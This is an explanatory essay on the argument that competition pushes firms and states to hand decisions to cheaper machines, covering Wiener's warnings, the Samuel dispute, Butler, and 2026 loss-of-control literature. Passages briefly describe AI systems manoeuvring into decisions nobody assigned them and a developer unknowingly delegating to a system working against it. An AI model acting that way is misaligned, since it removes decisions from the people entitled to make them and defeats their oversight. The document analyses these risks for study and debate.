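# Competitive pressure to hand decisions to machines once they are cheaper than people: Norbert Wiener's warnings and the economic argument

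## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

The idea that competition will push people into handing their decisions to machines starts from an ordinary business choice. A bank can have either a loan officer or software decide whether to approve a loan. Suppose the software becomes cheaper, even after counting the losses from bad loans. A bank that switches can then charge borrowers less or keep more profit, while a rival that keeps its officers has to match those rates at a higher cost. The rival will probably switch too, or shrink. Later the same choice comes up for setting interest rates, hiring and deciding which branches to close, and it comes up in other industries as well. At some point machines make so many decisions that people could not take them back without losses too great to bear, even though nobody chose that result and each manager was only approving a saving.

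Banks already face the choice of whether to hand lending decisions to machines. More than 100 banks and credit unions use lending software from the company Upstart. Upstart (2026) reported that 91% of its loans in the second quarter of 2026 needed no human involvement on its side.

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was warning of competitive pressure to hand decisions to machines by the late 1940s. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), he singled out "competition" as the key word. He founded cybernetics, which he described in *God and Golem, Inc* as "the study of control and communication in machines and living beings". Some later versions of the warning come from artificial life, a field that took shape in the late 1980s. Farmer and Belin (1990), following the computer scientist Chris Langton, define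 it in *Artificial Life* as the study of human-made systems that behave like living things.

### Deciding, executing and advising

A decision function is the part of a job that involves choosing what is done. For a loan officer, this means deciding whether to lend, how much and at what rate. Drawing up the contract and paying out the money is execution, and a bank can automate all of it while people still make every decision. Software can also make the decision and leave a person to carry it out, as can happen with Upstart's car loans and home-equity credit lines. Upstart counts these as fully automated if nobody at the company was needed between the rate request and approval, partly because some jurisdictions require a person to act before the money goes out. For personal loans, it counts only those that needed nobody all the way through to funding.

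Other writers divide the work in similar ways. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides any process of control into sensing, deciding and intervening. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI developers delegate their own research to AI agents. It separates executing work from reviewing it and from making decisions, and splits decision-making into setting a direction and authorising particular steps. In a bank, choosing which kinds of customer to pursue sets a direction, while approving one customer's loan authorises a step. Pistillo and colleagues find that these companies have delegated decision-making least. In principle, though, delegation could extend to the top of a company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) starts from the fact that company owners already leave most decisions to managers,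 and suggests that owners could one day leave even the monitoring of the business to machines.

Advice is harder to distinguish from a decision. When software gives a loan officer a credit score, the decision formally remains with the officer. The Court of Justice of the European Union had to rule on this distinction in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, the agency outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that lenders made the decisions. EU data-protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, so whether the restriction covered the score depended on whether the score counted as a decision or as preparation for one.

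The Court held that calculating the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also noted that, on the opposite reading, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not decided, and the bank could not give one because it generally did not have the information. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a finding of fact about what lenders do with scores. The same score could therefore be a decision at a bank whose officers always follow it but only advice at one where they often depart from it.

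Handover is also a matter of fact. It means the transfer of a decision function from people to a machine, whether or not a person still signs the result. A human reviewer, meaning someone who checks or can overrule the machine's decisions, may stay on after a handover. Whether the reviewer makes a difference depends on having effective control, which is the knowledge, time and ability to change the outcome, and not only formal control, which is the legal right to decide. Economists have long made a similar distinction within firms. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, takes it from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who argued in 1997 that real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. An adviser that selects which options a manager sees, and frames the trade-offs between them, already holds some of that authority. Delay can also make a formal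 right ineffective. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that human criticism of a fast machine may arrive long after it is relevant.

### Cost, loss and dependence

The cost threshold is the point at which a decision made by machine costs its owner less than one made by a person, counting wages, computing, supervision and errors. Write *w* for what the bank pays its officer per decision, *m* for the computing, *s* for supervising the machine, *q* and *p* for the error rates of officer and machine, and *L* for what an average error costs the bank. The machine is past the threshold when

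*m* + *s* + *pL* < *w* + *qL*.

The machine can therefore make more mistakes than the officer and still be cheaper, as long as the saving in wages, minus the cost of computing and supervision, exceeds the cost of the additional errors, (*p* − *q*)*L*.

*L* covers only the bank's own losses. When software wrongly refuses a sound applicant, the bank forgoes some interest, while the applicant may lose a house. The applicant's loss is an external loss, meaning harm from a wrong decision that falls on someone other than the party that chose the decision-maker. In an invented example, the software saves the bank $30 per application but makes two more errors per hundred applications, each costing the bank $500 and the applicant $2,000. The additional errors cost the bank $10 per application, so it switches. They cost the bank and applicants together $50 per application, so the switch leaves them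 a combined $20 per application worse off.

Competitive pressure is the loss a firm or state suffers by keeping human decision-makers when its rivals do not. Managers may notice this loss and respond, but the argument does not require them to. Market selection is the growth of lower-cost firms and the decline of higher-cost ones. Among banks, for example, it would shift business towards those that use software to make decisions, even if none of them changed its practices.

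Dependence is a state in which the holder of a decision function could not bear the losses from taking it back from machines. A bank that has run on software for fifteen years may have no officers left who can judge an application, and its other systems may need a score as input. To go back, it would have to hire and train people, and serve customers more slowly while its rivals carried on. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) models how dependence builds up with the formula *m*(*t* + 1) = *m*(*t*) + *δs*(*t*). Here *s* is the share of tasks that a system handles in a given period, *m* is the degree to which the organisation around it has adapted to it (neither letter has its earlier meaning), and *δ* sets the speed of adaptation. Because a share of tasks cannot be negative, and *δ* is presumably positive, *m* never falls. This is an assumption of the formula, and evidence would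 be needed to show whether real organisations behave this way.

Dependence also varies with the holder. A large bank might be able to afford a return to human officers that would ruin a small one, and a state might be able to afford a return that neither bank could.

### The five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines come to make a given decision at lower cost than people do.
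2. Removing the human reviewer lowers the cost further.
3. Firms and states that keep people in the decision lose ground to rivals that do not.
4. Many separate handovers, each of them reasonable taken alone, add up to dependence.
5. No actor can stop the process alone, and attempts at joint action fail.

The conclusion is that people lose control of decisions without anyone having chosen that outcome. Control can mean here what it means to Chin and colleagues, who define it as the ability to set goals one can plausibly attain and to attain them reliably. A society could lose control in this sense while keeping all its formal rights.

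Cheap machine decisions and competition would together be enough to bring software into the loan department, but not to remove people from it. If a reviewer were worth the expense, the process might stop at a point where each officer oversees a great many machine decisions and keeps real power over the doubtful ones. The premise about removing reviewers rules out that outcome.

Part of the economic argument is about speed. Pistillo and colleagues observe that a process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so the human steps become bottlenecks once machines do everything else, and automating each further step brings a larger gain than the one before. If software scores an application in a second and a reviewer needs twenty minutes, making the software faster saves almost no time while the reviewer stays. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* also considers cost. It treats an institution's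 costs as the sum of human review, machine work and delay, and infers that a competing institution will cut review on routine tasks first, then on progressively less routine ones. The sum has no separate term for errors, so it reflects the pressure to remove reviewers but omits the most obvious reason to keep them.

The step from separate handovers to dependence is different because it concerns the combined effect of many decisions. One bank's credit software does little to threaten anyone's control. The worry is that control could be lost once suppliers, customers, regulators and competitors have also handed decisions to machines, and each has arranged its work around the others' machines. *Behavioural feasible set* notes that established theories of delegation assume an organisation can always revise what it has delegated. Accepting the premise about dependence means rejecting that assumption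 for at least some important decisions. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a 2024 wiki page on a closely related argument, records the natural reply that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to themselves, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will.

The last premise turns a tendency into something like a prediction. Without it, the other four would describe a familiar problem in which each party's sensible choice harms the group and a law or treaty could fix it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay that takes the pessimistic side, argues that preventing the use of AI systems would be much harder than pausing their development, because nations, firms and individuals all compete and any of them may find that a machine offers a better way to do what they want.

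### Three claims that resemble it

Wiener also predicted mass unemployment, and readers have often treated the two warnings as one. Time's *Come the Revolution* reported as his "standard warning" that automatic factories might replace human hands and brains faster than society could absorb the people. But job losses and the handover of decisions can happen separately. A warehouse that replaces its packers with robots but keeps the same managers has cut jobs while handing over few decisions. If a bank keeps all its officers but they sign whatever the software recommends, it has handed over its lending decisions without dismissing anyone. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a later essay, judges that his predictions about work look naive in hindsight. Even if that is right, the argument about decisions is largely unaffected, because employment figures do not show who decides.

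A machine that seizes power is a separate concern, because the economic argument needs no machine with aims of its own. According to a summary by the security association ASIS International, the International AI Safety Report 2026 reserves "loss of control" for cases in which an AI system operates beyond anyone's control. The German news site heise, in *AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that the report lists effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy separately, as systemic risks. The economic argument is closer to that second category, although the version on the AI Impacts page includes a step in which AI systems manoeuvre into decisions that nobody assigned to them. Without that step, and with lower cost in place of superior competence, the argument is close to Wiener's concern.

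Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Other people may gain it instead. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, imagined a public that delegates its decisions to tools from the two leading AI companies and so increases the influence of their owners. But delegation can also give an AI control. Pistillo and colleagues worry about delegation mainly because a company might unknowingly delegate to a system that works against it.

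The argument also applies when machines decide well. A lender's software might be better than any officer at predicting who will repay, but people would still have lost control if they could no longer change what it does. Wiener warned of bad decisions too, using the example of an automatic bottle factory that maximizes output and bankrupts its owner with bottles nobody will buy. Bad decisions matter to the argument chiefly as external losses, which fall on others and so give the owner little reason to care. Mistakes at the owner's own expense discourage leaving decisions to machines. A bank whose software lent badly enough would lose money and, if it still could, go back to its officers.

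## What Wiener warned of, 1948 to 1964

Wiener's economic warning was that a machine that does simple mental work cheaply drives down what anyone will pay a person to do it. His other warning was about control of machines that work faster than people can check them, or that carry out an instruction to the letter with results nobody wanted. Most of his writing on the economics dates from 1947 to 1954. He was already writing about control in those years, and it became his main subject from 1960.

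### Mechanical slaves

Wiener's economic argument begins in the introduction to *Cybernetics*, written in 1947, which includes his remark about competition. He suggested that a fast computer could serve as the central nervous system of a factory. Photoelectric cells and thermometers would supply its data, motors would act on its output, and gauges would feed back what the motors had done. He thought that building an automatic factory would take only the kind of effort that had gone into wartime radar.

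Wiener called such machines "mechanical slaves", a comparison about cost. A slave owner pays for upkeep but not wages, so a free labourer competing for the same work must accept terms close to a slave's. Machines put workers in the same position, though without the cruelty. For example, Wiener said that no wage an American labourer could live on was low enough to compete with a steam shovel at digging. In effect, the machine's cost sets a ceiling on the wage for the same work.

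Machines such as the steam shovel had devalued the human arm, and Wiener expected computers to devalue the brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". He thought skilled scientists and administrators might still find work, as some skilled carpenters and dressmakers had after factories arrived. But once the change was complete, he expected the average person to have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

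That last forecast is conditional, which critics have sometimes missed. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* faults him for ignoring how workers displaced by machines move into other jobs. A reader pointed out in reply that Wiener was describing a world, not yet reached, in which machines could do any job an average person could do. In Wiener's lifetime, Mattick (1962), a Marxist critic of automation theories, observed that machines had always displaced workers without stopping the work force from growing. He also reported the fear that automation differed so much in degree from earlier technology that it was different in kind.

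Wiener did not claim to know whether the machines would be good for humanity, but he objected to judging them by the market, by "the money they save". An employer makes that judgment when working out whether a machine is cheaper than a person.

### The approach to the unions

Wiener felt a duty to pass on what he knew to the labor unions. Before 1948 he spoke to one or two senior people in the CIO, a federation of American industrial unions. They were sympathetic but could not take the matter further. He thought union officials knew a great deal about wages and shop-floor disputes but were unprepared for questions about whether labor had a future.

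He tried again on 13 August 1949 with a letter to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers, which is now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949). A leading industrial corporation had asked him whether it should start making automatic control devices, and he had turned it down. He would have recommended a small, cheap, fast computer, connected to instruments at one end and machinery at the other, which engineers could adapt to different industries by reprogramming it. He expected this to lead to factories without employees, and thought unemployment would probably become critical in ten to twenty years, or in as little as two if a war sped up development.

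The letter shows that Wiener was thinking about decisions as well as physical work. He described the threat as the replacement of labor "on the level not of energy, but of judgment". He suggested that the union help produce the machines and direct the profits to an organisation that worked for the benefit of labor. If Reuther preferred to suppress the ideas completely, Wiener would support that too, and he wanted no payment either way.

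According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, Wiener's outreach never led to the coordinated planning he thought necessary, and one reader who looked into it found only a few letters to two or three officials. More than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs to automation in a first wave that began in the 1960s. Wiener also tried to reach the public directly. Around 1949 he drafted an essay called "The Machine Age" for the New York Times, but he gave it up after a second draft. It lay in the archives of the MIT libraries until an independent scholar came across it in December 2012, according to the website BeyondTHC.

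### Which businesses would automate

Wiener took the argument to general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Later writers usually quote passages from the revised edition of 1954. Excerpts from a 1973 reprint circulate with the date 1950, but in them Wiener refers to "the first edition of this book", so they also come from the revised edition.

Wiener wrote in the 1954 text that the most powerful computers of the time cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, largely because nearly every one was a new design. He estimated that a standard model, built in batches of ten or twenty, would cost tens of thousands, and that a smaller machine good enough to run a factory would cost a few thousand. Programming the machine was skilled work, but a factory would need to pay for most of that work only once.

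Some plants had already handed decisions to machines because it was safer, and wages and competition had little to do with it. An emergency in an oil refinery, chemical works or atomic plant could do so much damage that engineers preferred to decide the response in advance and build it into the controls, rather than rely on "the excited judgment of somebody on the spot".

Wiener then turned to office work. Clerks were already doing statistical quality checks by following a standard procedure whose logic they did not understand. A computer could follow it too, and could also do most of the accounting and some of the filing. "The machine plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor," he wrote, and he expected it to reach "all labor performing judgments of a low level".

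Wiener made an exception for businesses that were too small to carry the capital cost or whose work was too varied. The reasoning can be reconstructed from the fixed cost per decision. If a machine and its program cost *F* and make *N* decisions over their lifetime, that cost is *F*/*N*. If *F* were $5,000, a plant that needed a million routine decisions would pay half a cent for each, while a shop that needed ten thousand would pay fifty cents. Varied work also raises the cost per decision, because each new kind of job needs a new program. Wiener could imagine such machines at a wholesale grocer or a car manufacturer, but not in a corner grocery or garage. Farm laborers had some protection too, because of the ground they covered and the variety of crops and weather they dealt with.

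The exception for small businesses holds only while each business has to buy its own machine. A supplier such as Upstart can spread the development cost over all the lenders that use its software, so a small lender no longer bears *F* alone.

Wiener expected industry to install the new machines "to the extent that they appear to yield immediate profits", whatever the long-term damage. He pointed to the lumber and mining industries, which in his view had taken all the profit they could and left the public to "pick up the pieces". He predicted a depression that would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke" and might ruin even the industries that had automated. An individual owner could still make a quick profit and get out before the crash, so others would bear much of the loss.

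Wiener admitted that the timing was an economic question and that he was no expert, but he repeated his guess of ten to twenty years. A major war would shorten that time, because the army would take workers out of the factories and the country would have to replace them with machines to keep production going. After the war, manufacturers could buy the surplus equipment.

### A softer edition and some receptive managers

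The 1954 edition is milder than the original. In the 1950 edition, Wiener warned against "a purely selfish exploitation" of the new machines and called the book a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings". Steve Heims, a historian who wrote the introduction to the 1989 reprint, finds the revision more philosophical and less political, and misses the bluntness of the first version. He connects the change with the anti-communist mood of the time, which gave a publisher reason to avoid attacks on capitalism. He also doubts that Wiener, who was busy with other projects, put much effort into the revision.

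But Wiener had also become more hopeful. He added to the 1954 text that he had taken part in two big meetings with management representatives and had been delighted by how many of them recognised the social dangers. He wrote, "I do not feel as thoroughly pessimistic" as in 1950. A paper he wrote in about 1952 has the same tone. Samuel (1981), commenting on that paper, quoted Wiener's view that the age of the machine could be a time of great prosperity and culture if people accepted "the primacy of man over his means of production". Arthur Samuel was the IBM researcher whose checkers program led to a public dispute with Wiener after that paper was written.

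One of the meetings may have been the Manhattan dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management where, Time reported, Wiener was guest of honor. Not all the managers there agreed with him. A vice president of Remington Rand described the company's UNIVAC computer, which could work out a payroll for 10,000 employees in 40 minutes, and said people had always taken up new tools gradually. Luther Gulick, the president of the Institute of Public Administration, was more worried. He said machines could now make decisions from facts they had observed and remembered, and estimated that they could replace 78.4% of the men in factories with more than 100 workers but only 16.5% of white-collar staff.

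Those proportions proved inaccurate. Samuel wrote in 1981 that automatic factories had come slowly because even menial factory work depends on vision and other abilities that engineers found hard to reproduce. Computers had gone further in handling information than Wiener expected. Samuel thought they would have been displacing many more white-collar workers than factory hands if the growing economy had not needed so much more data processing. Wiener therefore overestimated factory automation and, at least in the early 1950s, underestimated automation in offices, where most decision functions are.

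### Machines faster than their critics

Wiener came to the problem of control through his wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. Planes had become so fast that engineers had to have a machine calculate where to aim and handle some of the communication that people had previously done. By 1954, Wiener noted, ordinary computers also worked so quickly that human intervention in the middle of a calculation was "out of the question". People could take part only near the beginning and at the end.

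Wiener saw chess-playing machines as a warning of something more serious. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had suggested that such a machine could be a first step towards one that assessed military situations and chose the best move. Dubarle, a Dominican friar, went further in his review of *Cybernetics* in Le Monde in December 1948. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect information about production, markets and public psychology and work out the best policy for the state. With it, the state would become the best-informed player in every contest and could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and cooperation.

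Wiener answered that no machine of the time was remotely capable of taking control by itself. He was more afraid that some group of people would use such machines to increase their power over everyone else. He also thought leaders might govern by methods as narrow as if a machine had devised them. In his view, both sides in the Cold War were already doing something like this.

Wiener also saw a difficulty with machines that learn. The 1954 text distinguishes constraints permanently built into a machine from preferences it can revise with experience. If the rules of chess are only preferences, a learning machine may gradually move to a completely different task. People can at least examine the instructions of a machine that cannot learn before relying on it, since it will follow them literally, whereas a learning machine will not necessarily decide as its owners would have.

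In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), adapted from a lecture of December 1959, Wiener wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His evidence was a kind of checkers program that scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained or lost and freedom of movement, and played the move with the highest score. From time to time it reviewed past games to find which weights would have matched the wins best. After 10 to 20 hours, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Its weaknesses included a clumsy endgame, and it could score moves only on the factors it had started with, but Wiener still concluded that it had escaped the "completely effective control" of its maker.

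Wiener's argument about speed applies even to machines that lack originality. People may be able to understand everything a machine does, but only too late. A driver who sees a wall and brakes may hit it anyway, because seeing and braking take time. Wiener also drew a comparison with locomotor ataxia, in which patients with good muscles can be unable to stand because their nerves do not signal their body's position. Similarly, someone with a working off switch lacks effective control if they do not know when to use it.

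Delay ruins the owner of the bottle factory, who finds out about the unsaleable stock six months after production should have stopped. Wiener's war game has a different flaw. Designers could not train a machine on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use simulated ones. If the rules for winning the simulation did not match the country's real interests, the machine might achieve "a nominal victory on points" while destroying the country. Other manufacturers would at least learn from the bottle maker's bankruptcy to watch their stock, but nobody could count on learning from the war.

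Wiener also returned to the comparison with slavery, this time without the economic argument. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". A clever Greek slave, he supposed, must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. The analogy is weaker if the slave was pursuing his own wishes, since Wiener had not shown that machines had any. It works better if the master came to follow advice he could not judge. He would then have kept formal control but lost effective control, even with a perfectly loyal slave.

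### Keeping a handle within reach

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener was more specific about what control people should keep. People pursuing a goal normally check their progress and can turn back. Wiener warned against building that whole process into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree.

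Wiener thought that "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, were useful but not sufficient, because engineers can design a safe failure only for a danger they have recognised. They can design a pump to empty itself before it explodes, for example, because they know that pumps can explode.

Wiener's main proposal was to "render unto man the things which are man's" and give the computer what belongs to the computer. In translation, for example, a machine could produce several versions of each sentence, and an expert linguist would choose among them and correct the machine as a teacher corrects a pupil. The linguist could then handle far more text. Medical machines could likewise pick out evidence for a diagnosis but should leave the diagnosis to a doctor. He predicted that a closed system with no doctor in it would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths".

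These proposals include a human reviewer, though Wiener accepted that in translation the reviewer might be temporary. After enough correction, the machine might one day translate without the linguist, apart from an occasional refresher course. He did not discuss what a business would do if employing the linguist cost more than the machine's mistakes.

### Know-how and know-what

Wiener's distinction between "know-how", the ability to accomplish a purpose, and "know-what", the ability to decide what the purpose should be, connects his economic warning to his warning about control. The distinction appears in both editions of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In the closing pages of the 1950 edition, Wiener complained of "the American worship of know-how as opposed to know-what". The 1954 edition illustrates it with an engineer who bought an expensive player piano because he was interested in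 the mechanism, not the music. Wiener thought the typical modern American would likewise accept "the superior dexterity of the machine-made decisions" without asking much about the principles behind them.

Wiener compared the likely result to W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a magic paw for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

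The distinction connects the two lines of argument because both describe people who have stopped asking what they want. An employer who compares a clerk with a computer counts the money saved, and the designers of a war machine count points, but either number can go up while things that matter more get worse. Wiener wrote in 1954 that corporations, bureaus and armies are also machines, made of "flesh and blood", when they use people as cogs, and that entrusting decisions to them carries the same danger.

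Wiener mostly blamed people's character when he explained why they would hand their decisions to machines. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview of 24 February 1964, he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness". He said people were fascinated by gadgets and unwilling to make decisions, "whether you call it laziness or cowardice". He thought people used computers intelligently in only 10% of cases and often bought them as a substitute for intelligence they lacked. The 10% figure can only be an impression. Asked about unintelligent uses of automation, Wiener agreed there were some but said examples were not his field.

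*God and Golem, Inc.* describes more fully what Wiener called the gadget worshiper, an organiser who is impatient with people because they are unreliable and is delighted by a subordinate that never talks back or questions an order on moral grounds. Such a person may also want to avoid blame if a decision goes badly by leaving it to a device with "a presumed objectivity", just as members of a firing squad can take comfort from knowing that some of the rifles held blanks. Wiener conceded that this motive was hard to establish in any particular case.

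### How much of the competitive argument is Wiener's

Managers may hand decisions to machines because they are lazy or because competition forces them to, and the two causes call for different remedies. A more conscientious manager can refuse when the others are merely lazy, and may even do better than they do, but loses business by refusing when rivals are forcing the change.

Burck (1964) made that objection in a *Fortune* article, *Will the computer outwit man?* He answered the fear that people would abdicate important decisions to computers by saying that American business does not operate in a "monopolistic vacuum". He thought nothing would leave a company more vulnerable to "smart competitors" than letting a machine take over its responsibilities. On this view, competition protects human judgment. The argument is persuasive where the machine decides worse than people and the company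 bears the losses, but much weaker where the machine decides better or other people bear the losses.

Wiener wrote little about rivalry between firms. When he called competition the key word in 1948, he meant competition between workers and machines for the same job. Even a monopolist would have the same reason to replace its clerks. The industrialists in the 1954 text want a quick profit, and he does not suggest that they fear being undercut. In the 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he did say that automation had changed competition and "no longer fits in with laissez faire". But his example was a factory that could produce more than its whole market could consume, which is overproduction rather than rivalry between firms. He thought that gadget worshipers existed in the Soviet Union as well as in the United States, so he cannot have believed that the motive depended on markets.

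Wiener came closer to the competitive argument in his letter to Reuther. If the union was not interested, he would have to look for an employer with an honest labor policy, but he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust with his ideas and economically strong enough to keep them substantially in its own hands. So even a well-meaning firm might not be able to control how the technology was used. He also warned that staying silent would achieve little, since other people would have the same ideas. In January 1947 he had publicly refused to give a missile researcher a copy of one of his wartime papers, in an open letter that appears in the 1989 reprint of his book. Even then he admitted that the researcher could get the paper elsewhere and that he was protesting only "pro forma".

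Rivalry between states is easier to find in Wiener's work. He wrote in 1954 that replacing workers with machines might become a "life-or-death matter to the nation" in a war with a major power. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he suspected that the United States and Russia were both considering machines that would decide when to launch nuclear weapons. This was the closest he came to describing how a rival's possible actions put pressure on a decision-maker.

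Wiener clearly supplied the first of the argument's five premises, that machines come to make certain decisions more cheaply than people. He also had much of the last, since he saw that one person's refusal would not stop the process, and by 1964 he said that nobody could undo the knowledge behind it. He did not argue that firms without human decision-makers outcompete firms with them, or that competition will remove the human reviewer as a cost. Later writers added those steps. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, for example, starts from competition between nations, firms and individuals, whereas Wiener would have started from profit, war or a weakness for gadgets.

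Wiener also had only some kinds of decision in mind. In 1948 he expected skilled administrators to survive, and in 1954 he wrote of "judgments of a low level". In the 1960 article he thought the brain would remain superior at some level for a long time, even if that level kept moving upwards. In 1964 he still considered it uneconomical to make computers do what people did much better. He never predicted that competition might push machines into senior management.

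### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, whose program was Wiener's best evidence, answered him in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* contains the core of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer has specified. Anyone who disagreed, he said, had to believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion.

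In his May article, Wiener had already rejected the view that nothing comes out of a machine except what went into it, which he attributed to the man in the street. He objected to the conclusion people draw from it, that the machine's makers can interfere and change its policy whenever they like. Even if every move derives from the programmer's instructions, the programmer might be unable to predict it or understand it in time to stop it.

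Samuel's later account of his checkers program supports Wiener's argument. He told Burck in 1964 that the program consistently beat him, and insisted that it used no information or technique unknowable to people. It won through memory, accuracy and speed, doing in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years, so nobody could check the analysis before the next move. Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that the program beat its inventor until the inventor "learned a little more about checkers". People can therefore catch up if they have the time and a reason to study.

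Other programs of the period also challenged the claim that nothing new comes out of a machine. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) noted that some computer proofs were better than the ones their programmers would have thought of. One of them shows that the base angles of a triangle AOB are equal when the sides OA and OB are equal. It treats AOB and its mirror image BOA as two triangles and shows that they are congruent, without drawing any extra lines. Samuel could fairly reply that people had supplied the rules of geometry. The proof was implicit in what they put into the program, but no one had knowingly put it there.

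Samuel also made the stronger claim that people would always stay ahead of machines, because teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine itself will have. Burck reported that Samuel allowed one exception, an artificial brain as complex as a human one. Samuel thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

Learning systems have since contradicted him on this point. People still have to show such a machine how to learn, but they no longer have to understand what it will learn. IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still fits his description fairly well, because it relied on enormous speed and on chess knowledge that experts helped to program. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, instead started with the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself. Its developers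 could not have told it how to play as well as it did. The language models of the 2020s are similar. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, and training then sets billions of numerical weights that nobody chose individually.

The economic argument does not require a machine to have a will, and none of this proves that one does. Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981, when he wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, which he considered largely unjustified. He thought Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. The two men were closer on that point than their dispute suggests, since Wiener had written in 1954 that the danger came from what people make of the machine.

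## Butler, the later cyberneticians and the artificial-life writers

Wiener attributed the handover of decisions to people's motives, such as greed, fear of war and a dislike of deciding things. Other writers, the first of them before Wiener was born, paid less attention to motives because they treated machines as an evolving population. In their argument, buyers are the environment, and manufacturers copy whatever is useful enough to sell. Suppose one of two competing lending programs needs fewer loan officers. If banks buy more of that one, its maker will build the next version on it and rivals will imitate it. After enough rounds, most lending software will need very few officers, although no bank set out to remove them from the industry.

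### Butler's market for machines

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, applied Darwin's theory to machines four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler traced machines back to the lever, as a naturalist might trace animals to a common ancestor. He compared their useless parts to rudimentary organs and thought that watches might one day make clocks extinct.

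Butler made the important claim for the economic argument in passing, when he wrote that "subservience to the use of man" had done for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants. In other words, machines multiply because they serve people, and the ones that serve people best multiply fastest.

Butler expected people to end up in the position of horses and dogs, with machines as their masters. He thought the machines would treat people kindly because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, build new ones. But he also saw that this protection might not last, because machinery was already helping to make machinery and people had an interest in taking that further. Machines that needed less human help would be more useful, so people would favour them.

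The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. Butler wrote that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection would prove that "the mischief is already done". His test is close to the definition of dependence, since it depends on whether people could still go back to living without machines.

Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has got rid of its machines. One passage predicts that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing "at a cheaper rate", and that the change will be too gradual to offend their dignity at any one moment. It also predicts that the machines will always be at war with one another but will need people to carry on the struggle. In economic terms, two kinds of loom compete when the mills that own them compete, without the looms needing any aims of their own.

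It is hard to tell how much Butler feared this outcome and how much he was joking. In the preface to *Erewhon*, he recalled writing a second newspaper article that looked at machines from a different point of view. That less alarming view, which appears in the novel as the idea that machines are extra limbs, led him to a theory that he called "quite sound" and published in 1877.

### From cybernation to artificial life

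*Cybernation*, a report to the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions by the American social scientist Donald Michael (1962), described computers entering management decisions as well as factories. As Mattick explained, Michael used "cybernation" to mean automation and computers together, and his forecast for the next two decades assumed that the trends of the previous ten years would continue.

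Michael expected few people to be able to work productively with the machines. According to *Donald N. Michael on our future cybernation* (2014), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he thought they would probably have to develop the talent from childhood, with training as intensive as a classical ballerina's. He expected some of the others to work face to face with people. The rest would do public tasks designed by the government, work short hours and live on public support. He also considered sending some of them to poorer countries with less automation.

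If Michael was right about the training, most managers would have only formal control over the computers they used. He feared the change, and his subtitle, *The Silent Conquest*, recalls Butler's prediction that bondage would "steal upon us noiselessly". But he did not treat machines as an evolving population.

Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, predicted with Belin in 1990 that within fifty to a hundred years, organisms originally designed by people would reproduce and evolve by themselves. They meant this literally and considered it "unavoidable because of the economic incentives". They expected the first such organisms to be simple tools. Economic and political pressures would then make them more sophisticated, until they equalled or surpassed people at processing information and perhaps began to compete with them.

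Their most detailed economic example is a mine on the moon. A NASA study group had examined machines that would dig up aluminum, build copies of themselves and launch the metal into orbit for a space station. The group concluded that landing 100 metric tons of material would be enough to start the process. Self-copying makes commercial sense there because sending anything from Earth is so expensive. It makes less sense for ordinary software, which a person can already copy at almost no cost. Economic incentives are therefore a better explanation for why people would build ever more capable machines than for why they would let machines reproduce unsupervised.

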